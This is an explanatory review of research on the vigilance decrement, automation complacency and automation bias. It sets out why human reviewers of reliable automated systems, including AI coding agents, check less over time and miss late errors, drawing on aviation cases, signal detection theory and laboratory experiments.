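# Vigilance decrement and missed late errors when people over-rely on an automated agent

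## The pattern and the terms used to describe it

People who supervise an automated system that is usually right tend to check it less as the work goes on and then miss its later errors. One contributing effect is the vigilance decrement, in which people become less likely to detect rare events, or slower to respond to them, the longer they watch. The other is automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its risk warrants, so that its failures go unnoticed or are found late. Much of the older evidence comes from radar rooms, cockpits and process plants, while more recent work covers people who review the output of AI systems.

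### A session with forty outputs

Suppose a programmer spends an afternoon reviewing forty changes that an AI coding agent made to a billing program. The agent takes a request in plain language, edits the files and runs the tests itself. She reads the first ten changes line by line and finds nothing worse than a clumsy variable name. From the eleventh on, she skims, reading the agent's summary and approving the change once she sees that the tests passed. Change thirty-four rounds each line of an invoice before adding the lines up, although the company's rule is to round only the total, so some customers will pay a few pence too much. No test covers this case, and she approves the change in under a minute.

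This invented session illustrates most of the subject's terms. An agent is any automated system, such as an autopilot, that does part of a task under human supervision. The programmer is the operator, the person who supervises the agent and whose job includes catching its errors. The rounding mistake is a late error, which the agent makes late in a work session, usually after a run of correct work. It is also a silent defect, meaning that it triggers no alarm and fails no test, so only someone who looks for it will find it.

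By the thirty-fourth output, the programmer has been reviewing for perhaps three hours. If she misses a mistake she would have caught in her first half-hour, and only because of the time spent reviewing since then, the miss is due to the vigilance decrement. This can occur regardless of the agent's record, since people show the decrement on plain displays with no agent to trust. Her decision to start skimming at the eleventh output came instead from trust in the agent, after ten clean outputs had persuaded her that it was good at the task.

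Real users describe that step in similar words. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without careful evaluation. One recalled checking the work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another would ask an agent to build something, try a few functions and carry on without reading the code. Some did this knowingly, and one called it a problem of discipline, while another admitted that on a busy day the lapse might go unnoticed. These are recollections from a small group, and the interviews did not track how long anyone had been working, so they are better evidence about trust than about the effect of time.

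Complacency is hard to define exactly. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, found that definitions vary but generally share three features: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less often than they should, and performs worse as a result. They also report an objection to the last feature. If only a missed error can show that someone was complacent, the definition already includes the outcome that complacency should explain. In the invented session, the programmer skimmed number twenty exactly as she skimmed number thirty-four, but number twenty happened to be correct. It would be odd to call her complacent about one and not the other. The alternative is to compare how much an operator checks with how much checking the situation calls for, and to treat the missed error as a consequence. However, the right amount of checking is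 hard to determine when errors are rare.

Automation bias is related to complacency but distinct from it. It means relying on an automated system's advice, or its silence, instead of searching for evidence oneself. The programmer showed automation bias when she accepted "tests passed" as the answer to a question that the tests did not address, and complacency in how little she checked. The two overlap heavily in practice, but researchers had typically studied them separately until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed both and proposed a single explanation based on attention.

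Over-reliance means depending on an agent more than its reliability on the task justifies. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, called this "misuse" of automation and listed monitoring failures and decision biases among its results. Whether the programmer over-relied on her agent depends on how often it gets invoice arithmetic right, which she did not know. If the first thirty-three changes dealt with page layouts, her good experience with them was little evidence about the thirty-fourth.

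### Errors of omission and of commission

An operator who relies too heavily on an agent may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, which is an error of omission, or may act on wrong advice, which is an error of commission. *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA paper (Wiener and Curry, 1980), describes a Boeing 707 cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic when its autopilot disengaged so gently that the crew did not react. The aircraft went into a steep spiral and lost 30,000 feet before they recovered it. The crew made an error of omission because they did not look at instruments that would have shown the descent.

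On a takeoff from Denver, by contrast, a DC-9's stall warning went off at roughly 150 knots, just as the nose was about to lift. Airspeed and pitch both read normal, but the crew believed the warning, abandoned the takeoff and ran off the end of the runway. The aircraft was severely damaged and some people were injured. This was an error of commission, but hardly a careless one. Both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on takeoff before, yet Wiener and Curry thought the crew probably had little choice but to treat this one as real.

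Merritt and colleagues use "omission" slightly differently, to mean a failure to act on an accurate signal, and they count delayed responses as a further kind of failure. Wiener and Curry describe a captain whose ground proximity alarm went off three times during an approach. He landed anyway, crossing the runway threshold 61 knots too fast. This was also an omission by Merritt and colleagues' definition, but the captain seems to have ignored an agent more than relied on one. That is one reason to keep the narrower sense when discussing over-reliance.

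Code review somewhat blurs the distinction between errors of omission and commission. Every change an agent submits carries an implied recommendation to accept it, so the programmer who approved change thirty-four could fairly be said to have made both errors. Omission is the better description, because nothing warned her of the problem and she failed to find it herself. If the agent had told her that an old rounding function was redundant and she had deleted it on that advice, she would have made an error of commission.

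### Three timescales

A person's checking can decline over an afternoon, over months, or over a career. These declines have different causes and remedies, but discussions of human oversight often treat them as the same problem.

The decline within a session takes minutes or hours, and it is the main subject here. Rest may undo a good part of it.

Long-run drift is a change in how strictly someone reviews an agent over weeks or months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents over seven months. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's record, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and reviewers left fewer comments. This is evidence of drift, but it doesn't show whether reviewers become less strict as a day goes on. A reviewer could be equally strict from morning to evening each day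 and still approve more in July than in January. The analysis put each person's reviews in date order across the whole period, and the median reviewer had only seventeen of them.

People can also drift towards more checking. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of accepted agent-written changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written code. Both this finding and the one from Yu and colleagues could be true of the same projects, because this one concerns whether anybody reviews a change at all, and theirs concerns how readily a reviewer approves it.

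Loss of skill takes longer still, typically years. An operator who has lost the skill may check number thirty-four carefully and still not recognise a rounding fault. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of security risks in software that people build by conversing with an AI, lists declining skills, overtrust and approval fatigue as separate weaknesses of human checks. The automation researchers Kaber and Endsley made a similar list in 1997, which Gawron quotes in *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019). It includes the vigilance decrement, over-trust in computers, the decay of manual skill, and the loss of situation awareness, meaning the operator's knowledge of what the system and its surroundings are doing.

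### Where the idea came from

Systematic work on vigilance began during the Second World War, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar and sonar operators missed signals late in a watch. The term "complacency" came from aviation, where it was used in training departments and incident reports before psychologists tried to measure it.

A letter that Wiener and Curry printed in 1980 shows how people in aviation used the word "complacency". The writer, a flight training manager, had noticed that good first officers changed after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011. When they moved back to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains, they showed what he called "inactivity or complacency", and the airline doubled their en-route training time. He was describing how pilots behaved after they had spent months on an automated aircraft and then left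 it. He did not mention faults that a crew missed late in a flight. Later writers extended the word to that problem, which may explain some of the confusion about timescales.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects incident reports from aviation workers, defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", as quoted by Gawron. The definition combines a mood, a belief and a lapse of attention. ASRS says it still receives many reports that cite complacency, from people in many aviation jobs. In one, the pilot of a small Cessna blamed complacency for an engine failure and a landing away from the airfield. He had overlooked part of a checklist, which is a very different error from trusting an autopilot too much.

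Some safety specialists would rather drop the word "complacency." SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, summarizes their objections that nobody has defined the word precisely and that using it creates an illusion of understanding what causes the risk. The complaint is fair when an investigator writes "complacency" and explains no further. It is weaker against experiments that record how often operators look at the automated part of their task, because there the word refers to something other people can count.

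The best-known statement of the whole problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge wrote that designers often regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate what they can and leave the operator to do the rest and watch the machine. Even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens, and operators do not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Adding an alarm leaves the problem of who will notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not help much either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The skills needed for taking over also fade from lack of use. The deepest irony is that if a computer is used because it decides faster and on more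 information than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them.

Bainbridge describes both of the effects in the invented session, time spent watching and a long good record, but does not try to separate them. Her half-hour limit needs to be applied with care, because it rests on studies of displays on which almost nothing happens, while a code reviewer gets something new to read every few minutes. Wiener and Curry had already pointed out that vigilance research dealt mainly with perception, such as detecting a light, while most real monitoring also takes reasoning. They asked whether complex monitoring gets worse with time on watch at all, and if so, whether the decline is "perceptual, cognitive, or criterial".

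The response criterion is how much evidence an operator wants before reporting an error. When the criterion rises, both the hit rate (the share of real errors reported) and the false alarm rate (the share of correct outputs wrongly reported as errors) fall. Sensitivity is how well the operator can tell errors from correct work, regardless of how readily they report errors. A tired programmer who approves code with rounding mistakes may have stopped seeing them, or she may half-see them and let them go, and her approval looks the same either way.

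### Time, trust and the error itself

Incident reports cannot easily show which cause was responsible. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, cite an earlier count from NASA's reporting system, in which 77% of the incidents with suspected over-reliance also involved a probable vigilance failure. This overlap does not show that time on watch caused the failures, because a crew can stop watching ten minutes into a flight.

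Another analysis of the same system's reports examined why pilots had failed to monitor in 143 incidents from 1986 to 1992. The most common reason, Gawron notes, was distraction by another task, ahead of both poor vigilance and over-reliance on automation. Her example is the Eastern Airlines L-1011 that crashed near Miami in December 1972. The crew had put the aircraft on autopilot at 2,000 feet while they dealt with a landing-gear light that had not come on. The autopilot disengaged, and the aircraft sank in a slow spiral. An altitude chime sounded, but the crew flew into the ground without noticing the descent. They were busy and relying on the autopilot, and the descent was gradual, but the accident alone does not show how much each of these factors contributed.

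Unlike the details of the accident, those of the invented session can be changed. If the rounding mistake came at number four, when the programmer was reading every line, and she still approved it, then the error was hard to see, and neither fatigue nor trust would be needed to explain the miss. If the mistake stayed at number thirty-four but the agent made an obvious error at number thirty, she might read the next few changes closely, even after just as many hours of work. One of the people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". If the agent instead made no visible errors and she rested for an hour before number thirty-four, she would be less tired but have no new reason to distrust the agent. Experimenters can make such changes with seeded errors, which are known mistakes they place in the work to see whether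 the operator catches them. When an operator misses a late error, how much of the miss is due to time, how much to trust in the agent, and how much to the error itself?

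## Why detection falls the longer people watch

The effect of time is easiest to study when people have no automated agent to trust, as in Mackworth's wartime research on missed radar signals. He began it at the request of the Royal Air Force, whose observers were hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay. The observers had long training and obvious reasons to look hard, according to the National Academies' research review *Vigilance and Target Detection*.

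### Mackworth's clock

In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, a volunteer watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white face at one step per second and reported each time it skipped a step. It skipped about twelve times every half-hour, according to io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*. A two-hour session therefore had roughly 48 skips in about 7,200 movements, or one in 150.

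Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour, then more slowly until the end of the session. According to the National Academies review, in later experiments with many kinds of display the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. On especially demanding displays, the decline began within the first few minutes.

These figures make it hard to blame time alone for the missed rounding error in the invented session. At thirty-four changes in about three hours, the programmer would have reached only change six or seven after thirty-five minutes. If her detection fell on the usual laboratory schedule, nearly all of the drop came before she started to skim.

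Mackworth also varied what happened during the watch. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, describes volunteers who rested for thirty minutes after the first half-hour and came back to full performance. Others watched for two hours while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Their detection then rose sharply. Mackworth warned a further group to expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft on a second display would supposedly enter a danger zone, but the warning made no difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, conclude that the call helped because it interrupted the watch, and that urging people to pay attention had no effect. But the call did both at once, so the result doesn't show which one helped.

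### Seeing less or reporting less

Researchers use signal detection theory to distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a rise in the response criterion. Each item an operator inspects leaves an impression of how much it looks like an error. Errors tend to leave stronger impressions than correct items, but both vary, and researchers model the two sets of impressions as overlapping bell curves of equal width. The operator reports an error whenever the impression passes a cutoff, which is the response criterion.

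Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is how far the cutoff lies above the midpoint between the peaks. Both follow from the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2%) is about −2.

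A hypothetical inspector checks bottles for cracks. Early in her shift, she reports 90% of the cracked bottles and wrongly reports 5% of the sound ones. Since z(90%) is 1.282 and z(5%) is −1.645, her d′ is 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93, and her c is −½(1.282 − 1.645), or about 0.18. Late in the shift, she reports 70% of the cracked bottles and 2% of the sound ones. The z values are now 0.524 and −2.054, so her d′ is about 2.58 and her c is about 0.76.

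Both measures have changed, and her hit rate has dropped by twenty points. We can estimate how much each change contributed to the drop by varying one measure while holding the other constant.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the shift | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Late in the shift | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 |
| If only the criterion had changed | 76% | 1.3% | 2.93 | 0.76 |
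| If only sensitivity had changed | 87% | 7% | 2.58 | 0.18 |

A stricter cutoff alone would have lowered the inspector's detection rate from 90% to 76%. The loss of sensitivity alone would have lowered it only to 87%, and would have increased her false alarms. Her detection rate fell mostly because she became more reluctant to report cracks, not because her eyesight was failing. A manager could partly reverse that reluctance by asking her to put doubtful bottles aside, though this would produce more false alarms. The same request would help much less if an inspector could no longer tell cracked bottles from sound ones.

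### When sensitivity falls

The first experimenters to apply this theory to long watches disagreed. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the change to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague measured a real fall in d′. Klein and Feltmate point out that Broadbent and Gregory's volunteers did not show the usual decline in detections, so there was little decline for a stricter criterion to explain. In 1977 the psychologist John Swets reviewed about thirty further applications. The criterion nearly always became stricter with time. d′ seldom fell, and when it did, the fall was around 20%.

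In 1979 Raja Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only if the judgement relies on memory and the items come quickly. In one of his experiments, people listened for 45 minutes to sounds that came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Some listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, and each sound contained everything they needed for the judgement. Others heard only tones and had to notice when one was slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell for both tasks at both rates, as they would if people were growing more reluctant to report. But sensitivity, measured as d′, fell only among those who had to remember the loudness and heard 30 tones a minute.

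Checking code against a rule about when to round loads memory, but one change every five minutes is far from a fast rate. If Parasuraman was right, code reviewers should catch fewer errors over time mainly because they become more reluctant to object.

See and colleagues concluded in 1995 that losses of sensitivity were far more common than Parasuraman had expected. They pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition, they divided the drop in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of random error. The average was 0.71, and the great majority of conditions showed some drop. Slow sensory judgements with no memory load, where Parasuraman expected no loss, averaged 0.91, compared with 0.72 for fast sensory judgements that did load memory. The 0.91 average came from only seven conditions, though, and some other combinations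 had just one or three.

### False alarms near zero

In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that many of these measured losses were not losses of sensitivity. When people become more reluctant to report, their hits and false alarms should both fall. But Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that false alarms can barely fall if an operator makes almost none to begin with. A drop in hits alone then looks just like a loss of sensitivity.

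Suppose the inspector sees a hundred sound bottles in each half of her shift. In the first half, she wrongly reports one of them and catches 90% of the cracked bottles, for a d′ of 3.61. In the second half, she is stricter but equally sensitive, and catches 70%. Her false alarm rate should now be about one in a thousand, so she will probably report none of the hundred sound bottles. A rate of zero has no finite z, so an analyst must substitute a small number. If the analyst uses half a false alarm per hundred, her d′ comes out at 3.10, about half a unit lower, even though her sensitivity has not changed.

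Thomson and colleagues supported the argument with an experiment in which people watched a stream of words and responded to any four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For a second group, some of the other words were lures, naming creatures without four legs, which appeared as often as the targets and were easier to mistake for them. When the analysis included every word, d′ seemed to fall in both groups. When it compared only targets and lures, which drew enough false alarms to measure, people had become more reluctant to respond but no worse at telling the two apart.

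Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, defended the older view. They pointed to the large and consistent losses that See and colleagues had found, and noted that false alarms can rise when sensitivity falls, so a low starting rate does not always hide a real loss. They also argued that a false alarm rate of zero distorts estimates of the criterion as well as d′, so researchers cannot use it to dismiss one estimate and keep the other. That is a fair point, but it does little to support the 1995 averages, because it is another reason to distrust any measurement made with so few false alarms. Klein and Feltmate accept that a measured loss can be an artifact but reject the idea that sensitivity never falls.

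### Lapses of attention

Both sides in that exchange measured people as if they attended to every item. Jerison and Pickett had already suggested in 1963 that part of the decline comes from people who stop attending to the display, and this can look like the other two causes.

Suppose that late in her shift the inspector spends a fifth of the time thinking about something else and reports nothing during those lapses, but is otherwise as sharp and as ready to report as she was at the start. Her hit rate drops from 90% to 72% and her false alarm rate from 5% to 4%. These rates give a d′ of 2.33 and a c of 0.58, so she appears to have lost sensitivity and become stricter, although the only change is that her attention lapses.

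Gyles, Yamani and McCarley explain in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that two rates are not enough to tell three or four causes apart. Experimenters get more information by varying the strength of the signals and plotting how often people report them at each strength, which usually gives an S-shaped curve. If people become stricter, the whole curve moves sideways, and if they lose sensitivity, it becomes less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because someone who isn't attending will miss even an obvious signal. If people sometimes guess "yes" during a lapse, the bottom of the curve rises.

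McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared psychometric curves from the first and last parts of a visual task that 99 young adults performed. In the last part, people had a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, applied the method to existing data from 553 people on a different task and found a stricter criterion and more lapses, but no loss of sensitivity. They suggested that sensitivity fell in the earlier study because volunteers had to remember a standard, and their memory of it became less precise while their perception did not worsen.

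In the next experiment, reported in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) tried to provoke a loss of sensitivity by having 356 people judge noisy displays forty times a minute, well above the rate at which sensitivity should suffer. The volunteers became stricter about answering "yes", lapsed more often and guessed "yes" less often, but the data were decisively against any loss of sensitivity. A reanalysis also traced the apparent loss in an earlier study to a fault in the statistical model.

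Some recent results still suggest that sensitivity itself falls. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) reported a large fall in d′ over eighteen minutes among people who received no feedback, and a smaller one among those who did. But this was the ordinary d′, which lapses can lower, as they did for the inspector. Most people on a long watch probably become more reluctant to report and look away more often, and true losses of sensitivity probably do occur, but less often than the 1995 averages suggest. Lapses are the more serious problem for anyone who depends on a human check, because a reluctant operator will still report a blatant error, while one whose mind is elsewhere may miss it.

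### Why people become reluctant or look away

One long-standing explanation, developed by Joel Warm and colleagues, is that watching is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. If so, detection should fall most steeply on the most demanding tasks, rest should restore it, and encouragement should do little once resources are low. The National Academies review reports that people generally rate the workload of watching above that of mental arithmetic, and in one study their fatigue ratings rose by 120% over forty minutes. Blood flow in the brain also slows during a watch, and slows more when the task puts a load on memory, which Fraulini and colleagues take as a sign that a physical resource is running down.

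Chong and Baldwin (2021) object in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* that after decades of research nobody has settled what these "resources" are. The brain uses about as much total energy at rest as during a demanding task, and a change in blood flow does not imply an equal change in the fuel that brain cells burn. The new findings on sensitivity are also a problem for the depletion account, which theorists had used mainly to explain why sensitivity falls.

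Other researchers think that people on watch have too little to do, so they become bored and let their minds wander to keep themselves stimulated. If so, lapses should be common and the dullest displays should produce the worst declines. Adams and colleagues found little or no decline over several hours when people monitored complicated displays with up to 36 sources of signals, although those people missed plenty of signals throughout. Jerison, however, gave people three displays at once and found a decline from the first signal. Boredom alone also cannot explain why faster events, which give people more to do, tend to make the decline worse.

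Thomson, Besner and Smilek combined parts of both views in 2015. They proposed that the total supply of attention stays the same, but that people gradually lose control over it and more of it goes to their own thoughts. If so, mind wandering should increase as detection falls, and a person who is doing badly should still have plenty of attention available. Kurzban and colleagues had suggested in 2013 that the decline is closer to a choice. In their account, people keep comparing the value of the task with that of whatever else they could be doing, and the task feels more effortful as the alternatives become more attractive. Detection should then fall faster for an operator with a phone on the desk than for one without, and a bonus announced halfway through the watch should restore performance without any rest.

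Mackworth's half-hour break does not show which of these accounts is right, since a rest could help on any of them. His telephone call is better evidence, because the volunteers who received it had no real rest and still improved sharply. That is hard to explain if their resources had run out, although a defender of depletion could reply that they drew on a reserve. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, summarize newer experiments in which motivation and interest reduced both the decline and the mind wandering that went with it. They see this as evidence that the decline reflects priorities more than lost capacity. Smilek helped write the theory of failing control, so he is hardly neutral, but the three do not claim that the evidence settles the question in its favor, and they expect several causes to operate together.

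Klein and Feltmate also doubt that one explanation covers every case. They describe a similar decline in jumping spiders, which caffeine reduced, so part of the cause may be simpler than the ones in these theories.

### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disk varied between 2% and 36%. Both hits and false alarms were higher when larger disks were more common, so people who rarely saw a target were less ready to report one.

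People tend to miss a larger share of an agent's errors when those errors are rarer, even when they have watched for the same amount of time. Suppose two operators start work together, one supervising an agent that errs once in five outputs and the other an agent that errs once in fifty. At the same minute of the watch, the second operator will tend to miss a larger share.

Rarity and time are easy to confuse because people need time to learn how rare the targets are. When the psychologist A. Craig examined thirty published experiments in 1978, he found that watchers typically began by reporting more signals than there were, then cut back until the two numbers roughly matched. Their hit rates fell because they had come to expect fewer signals, though they might have been as alert as ever. Fraulini and colleagues reply that Craig blamed this pattern on poor training, and that it cannot be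 typical of long watches. Training does have a lasting influence. The National Academies review cites several studies in which people who had practised with frequent signals later did better than people who had practised with rare ones, whatever the signal rate in the test.

An experimenter can separate the effect of time on task from the effect of rare targets by holding the target rate steady and testing the same people at several rates. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, a conference study, 56 people watched a stream of pictures for any that stayed on screen slightly too long. These targets made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the pictures, and detection still fell with time on task. The two effects can also reinforce each other. Baddeley and Colquhoun's volunteers became somewhat stricter about what they reported as a target as the session went on, especially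 when targets were rare. Someone monitoring a good agent late in a long session faces both conditions, because the agent's errors are rare and the person has been watching for a long time.

### Experienced operators at work

Researchers still dispute how far these findings apply to experienced people doing their own jobs. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, think they apply widely. They cite a review of occupational research in which performance fell within five to fifteen minutes in military, medical, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding work. Lifeguards got worse from as early as five minutes into continuous surveillance, and experience affected the size of the decline but did not prevent it. In an older study, soldiers on three hours of simulated sentry duty became slower to spot pop-up silhouettes of enemy troops. The researchers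 recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less.

Sharpe and colleagues overstate part of their case. Partial eta squared values in the occupational review often exceeded 0.70, which they take to mean that time on task accounts for most of the variation in performance. But partial eta squared leaves out the variation that other factors explain and, when researchers test the same people repeatedly, the lasting differences between those people. A high value can mean that almost everyone declined by a small amount. The lower accuracy of radiologists after an overnight shift, another of their examples, may be due as much to lost sleep as to time spent looking.

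One counter-argument is that experienced operators compensate by using their knowledge of the situation and of procedures. A programmer's display also differs from Mackworth's clock. A skip on the clock was over in a second, so anyone who glanced away at that moment missed it. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when the signal stays in view. A rounding error stays in the file, so the programmer can miss it only by not reading the line or by reading it without understanding it.

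Results have also been much less consistent for tasks that require thought than for tasks that require close looking or listening. Gyles and colleagues asked volunteers to imagine guarding a computer network. Every second and a half, they saw four three-digit readings and judged whether together these indicated an attack. Among the 180 people in the analysis, the hit rate fell by only about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes of a twelve-minute session, too little to count as a clear decline. In a statistical model of their answers, lapses appeared to rise from 5% to 7% of trials, but people also appeared to get better at estimating the readings, which partly hid the effect. The participants were online volunteers rather than security staff, and twelve minutes is a short watch.

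Practice may protect some operators more than others. Fisk and Schneider trained people for several hundred trials, until they could do a detection task almost effortlessly, and found that their performance then stayed stable throughout the session. Lifeguards and radar observers might reach that point because they look for much the same thing every day. Code reviewers have to look for a different mistake in each change, so such practice would probably help them less, although they can at least reread a line.

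## How a reliable agent draws attention away

Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, whose only task was to watch the clock, people who supervise an agent usually have other work, and every correct output gives them a reason to turn to that work. After ten clean changes in the invented session, the programmer expected the next ones to be clean too, so she began to skim. She then found fewer of the agent's mistakes, which made its record look better and gave her even less reason to read closely.

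Suppose the agent gets one change in twenty wrong and its reviewer reads only one in five. In a hundred changes the agent makes five mistakes, and she will probably see one of them. If she judges the agent only by the twenty changes she read, she correctly estimates its error rate at one in twenty. But if she also counts every unread change that caused no trouble as a success, her estimate falls to one in a hundred. Customer complaints might correct her estimate later, but probably not on the same day.

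Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey describe this as a feedback loop in *Misuse of automation* (2010). Correct advice raises the operator's trust, so the operator checks less, and because a skipped check usually does no harm, the operator keeps skipping checks. They expected a second loop to counteract the first, in which noticing a failure lowers the operator's trust and the operator resumes checking.

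### The flight-simulation experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the standard evidence in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, testing forty people across two experiments. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the main design and reported results from 24 adults.

The volunteers sat at a screen showing three flight tasks. In one window, they used a joystick to keep a drifting target centered, and in another they pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level. The third window had four gauges whose pointers wobbled around the middle. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer shifted away from the middle, which counted as a malfunction. An automated routine was supposed to catch these malfunctions. When it caught one, a red light came on and the routine fixed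 the malfunction within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the volunteer had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the malfunction cleared by itself.

Some volunteers had a routine with constant reliability. For half of them, it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block, leaving two for the volunteer to catch. For the other half, it caught nine, leaving seven. The remaining volunteers had a routine that alternated between these two levels from block to block. The constant and variable groups therefore had the same average number of malfunctions to catch over each pair of blocks.

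Everyone first practised all three tasks by hand, and both groups were good at spotting faults. The experimenters then told the volunteers that the gauges were now automated, so they should concentrate on the other two tasks. They added that the automated routine was not completely reliable and that the volunteers had to catch whatever it missed. The volunteers worked for four half-hour sessions.

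In the first ten minutes the groups did not clearly differ. By about twenty minutes, the group whose routine had constant reliability was missing many more failures, and the gap kept growing. After forty minutes the variable group was still catching over 80%, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. In their 2010 review of complacency and bias, Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey put the average detection rates at 82% for the variable group and 33% for the constant group. When the experimenters switched the routine off for the last twenty minutes, the constant group improved but still did not catch up.

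In the second experiment the gauges were the only task. People detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. So a steady record made people careless only when they also had something else to do, at least over sessions of this length. The instructions may have contributed, since the volunteers with three tasks had been told that two of them deserved their attention. But both reliability groups were told this, so it cannot explain the gap between them.

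It is less clear where the attention went. If the constant group had neglected the gauges to attend to the joystick and the fuel, it should have done better than the variable group at those two tasks, but it did not. Parasuraman and colleagues welcomed this result because it meant that the variable group had not made its extra detections by neglecting the other tasks. But the result fits poorly with the idea that other work absorbs the attention people withdraw from an agent.

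The scores may have been too crude to show a benefit. In a companion experiment from the 1992 report, fuel management seemed to improve when another task was automated, but people's scores varied too much for the improvement to be significant. Automating the joystick task in that experiment also made people more accurate on the gauges, so freed attention can go to other work, although this benefit faded with practice. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) found that people doing simulated air traffic control with automation had less workload and felt less engaged, but did no better on their other tasks. Some of the freed attention probably goes to nothing useful, as when people's attention lapses on a long watch.

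### Why varying reliability kept people checking

Parasuraman and his co-authors had predicted the difference from what the psychologist Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment. People form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and the view hardens each time the device behaves the same way. Routine, repetition, and very high or very low workloads encourage this. People have a reason to reconsider how good an automated routine is when it catches fourteen malfunctions in one block, nine in the next, and fourteen in the one after, but not when it catches fourteen in every block.

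This would also explain why people whose routine caught only nine malfunctions in every block did about as badly as people whose routine caught fourteen. That result is surprising because the first group had seven failures to find in ten minutes instead of two, and people usually find a larger share of targets when targets are common. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that the routine's consistency mattered but its average reliability, within this range, did not. If they divided their 24 volunteers evenly, however, each of these two subgroups had only six people, too few to rule out a moderate difference. In another experiment in 1993, by May, Molloy and Parasuraman, people caught more failures with a less reliable routine, though still fewer than when they did the whole task by hand.

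The display may also have helped keep the volunteers' opinions from changing. Every success turned on a red light, whereas a failure left the green light on and then disappeared, so a volunteer who missed a failure never found out about it. Someone who stopped looking at the gauges early could have missed seven failures in every block and still believed that the routine was doing well. The variable group may have avoided this because they were still looking when the first change came, but the experiment did not test that.

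Singh, Tiwari and Singh later ran a similar simulation with 120 non-pilots, five times as many participants as in the 1992 report, and again found more complacency when reliability was constant and high. Indramani Singh worked on both studies, so the second usefully repeats the first but isn't independent of it.

A failure that people notice can have a lasting effect. Reichenbach and colleagues trained 88 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid offered a diagnosis, and the student could accept it at once or first check it by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs. The experimenters warned everyone to check every diagnosis. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the experiment was wrong. It then got either five or twenty right before making a final mistake.

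Among the students who worked with the aid for longest, those who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed for a full check, compared with 92.0% for the others. The difference lasted through all four half-hour blocks. At the end, nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one.

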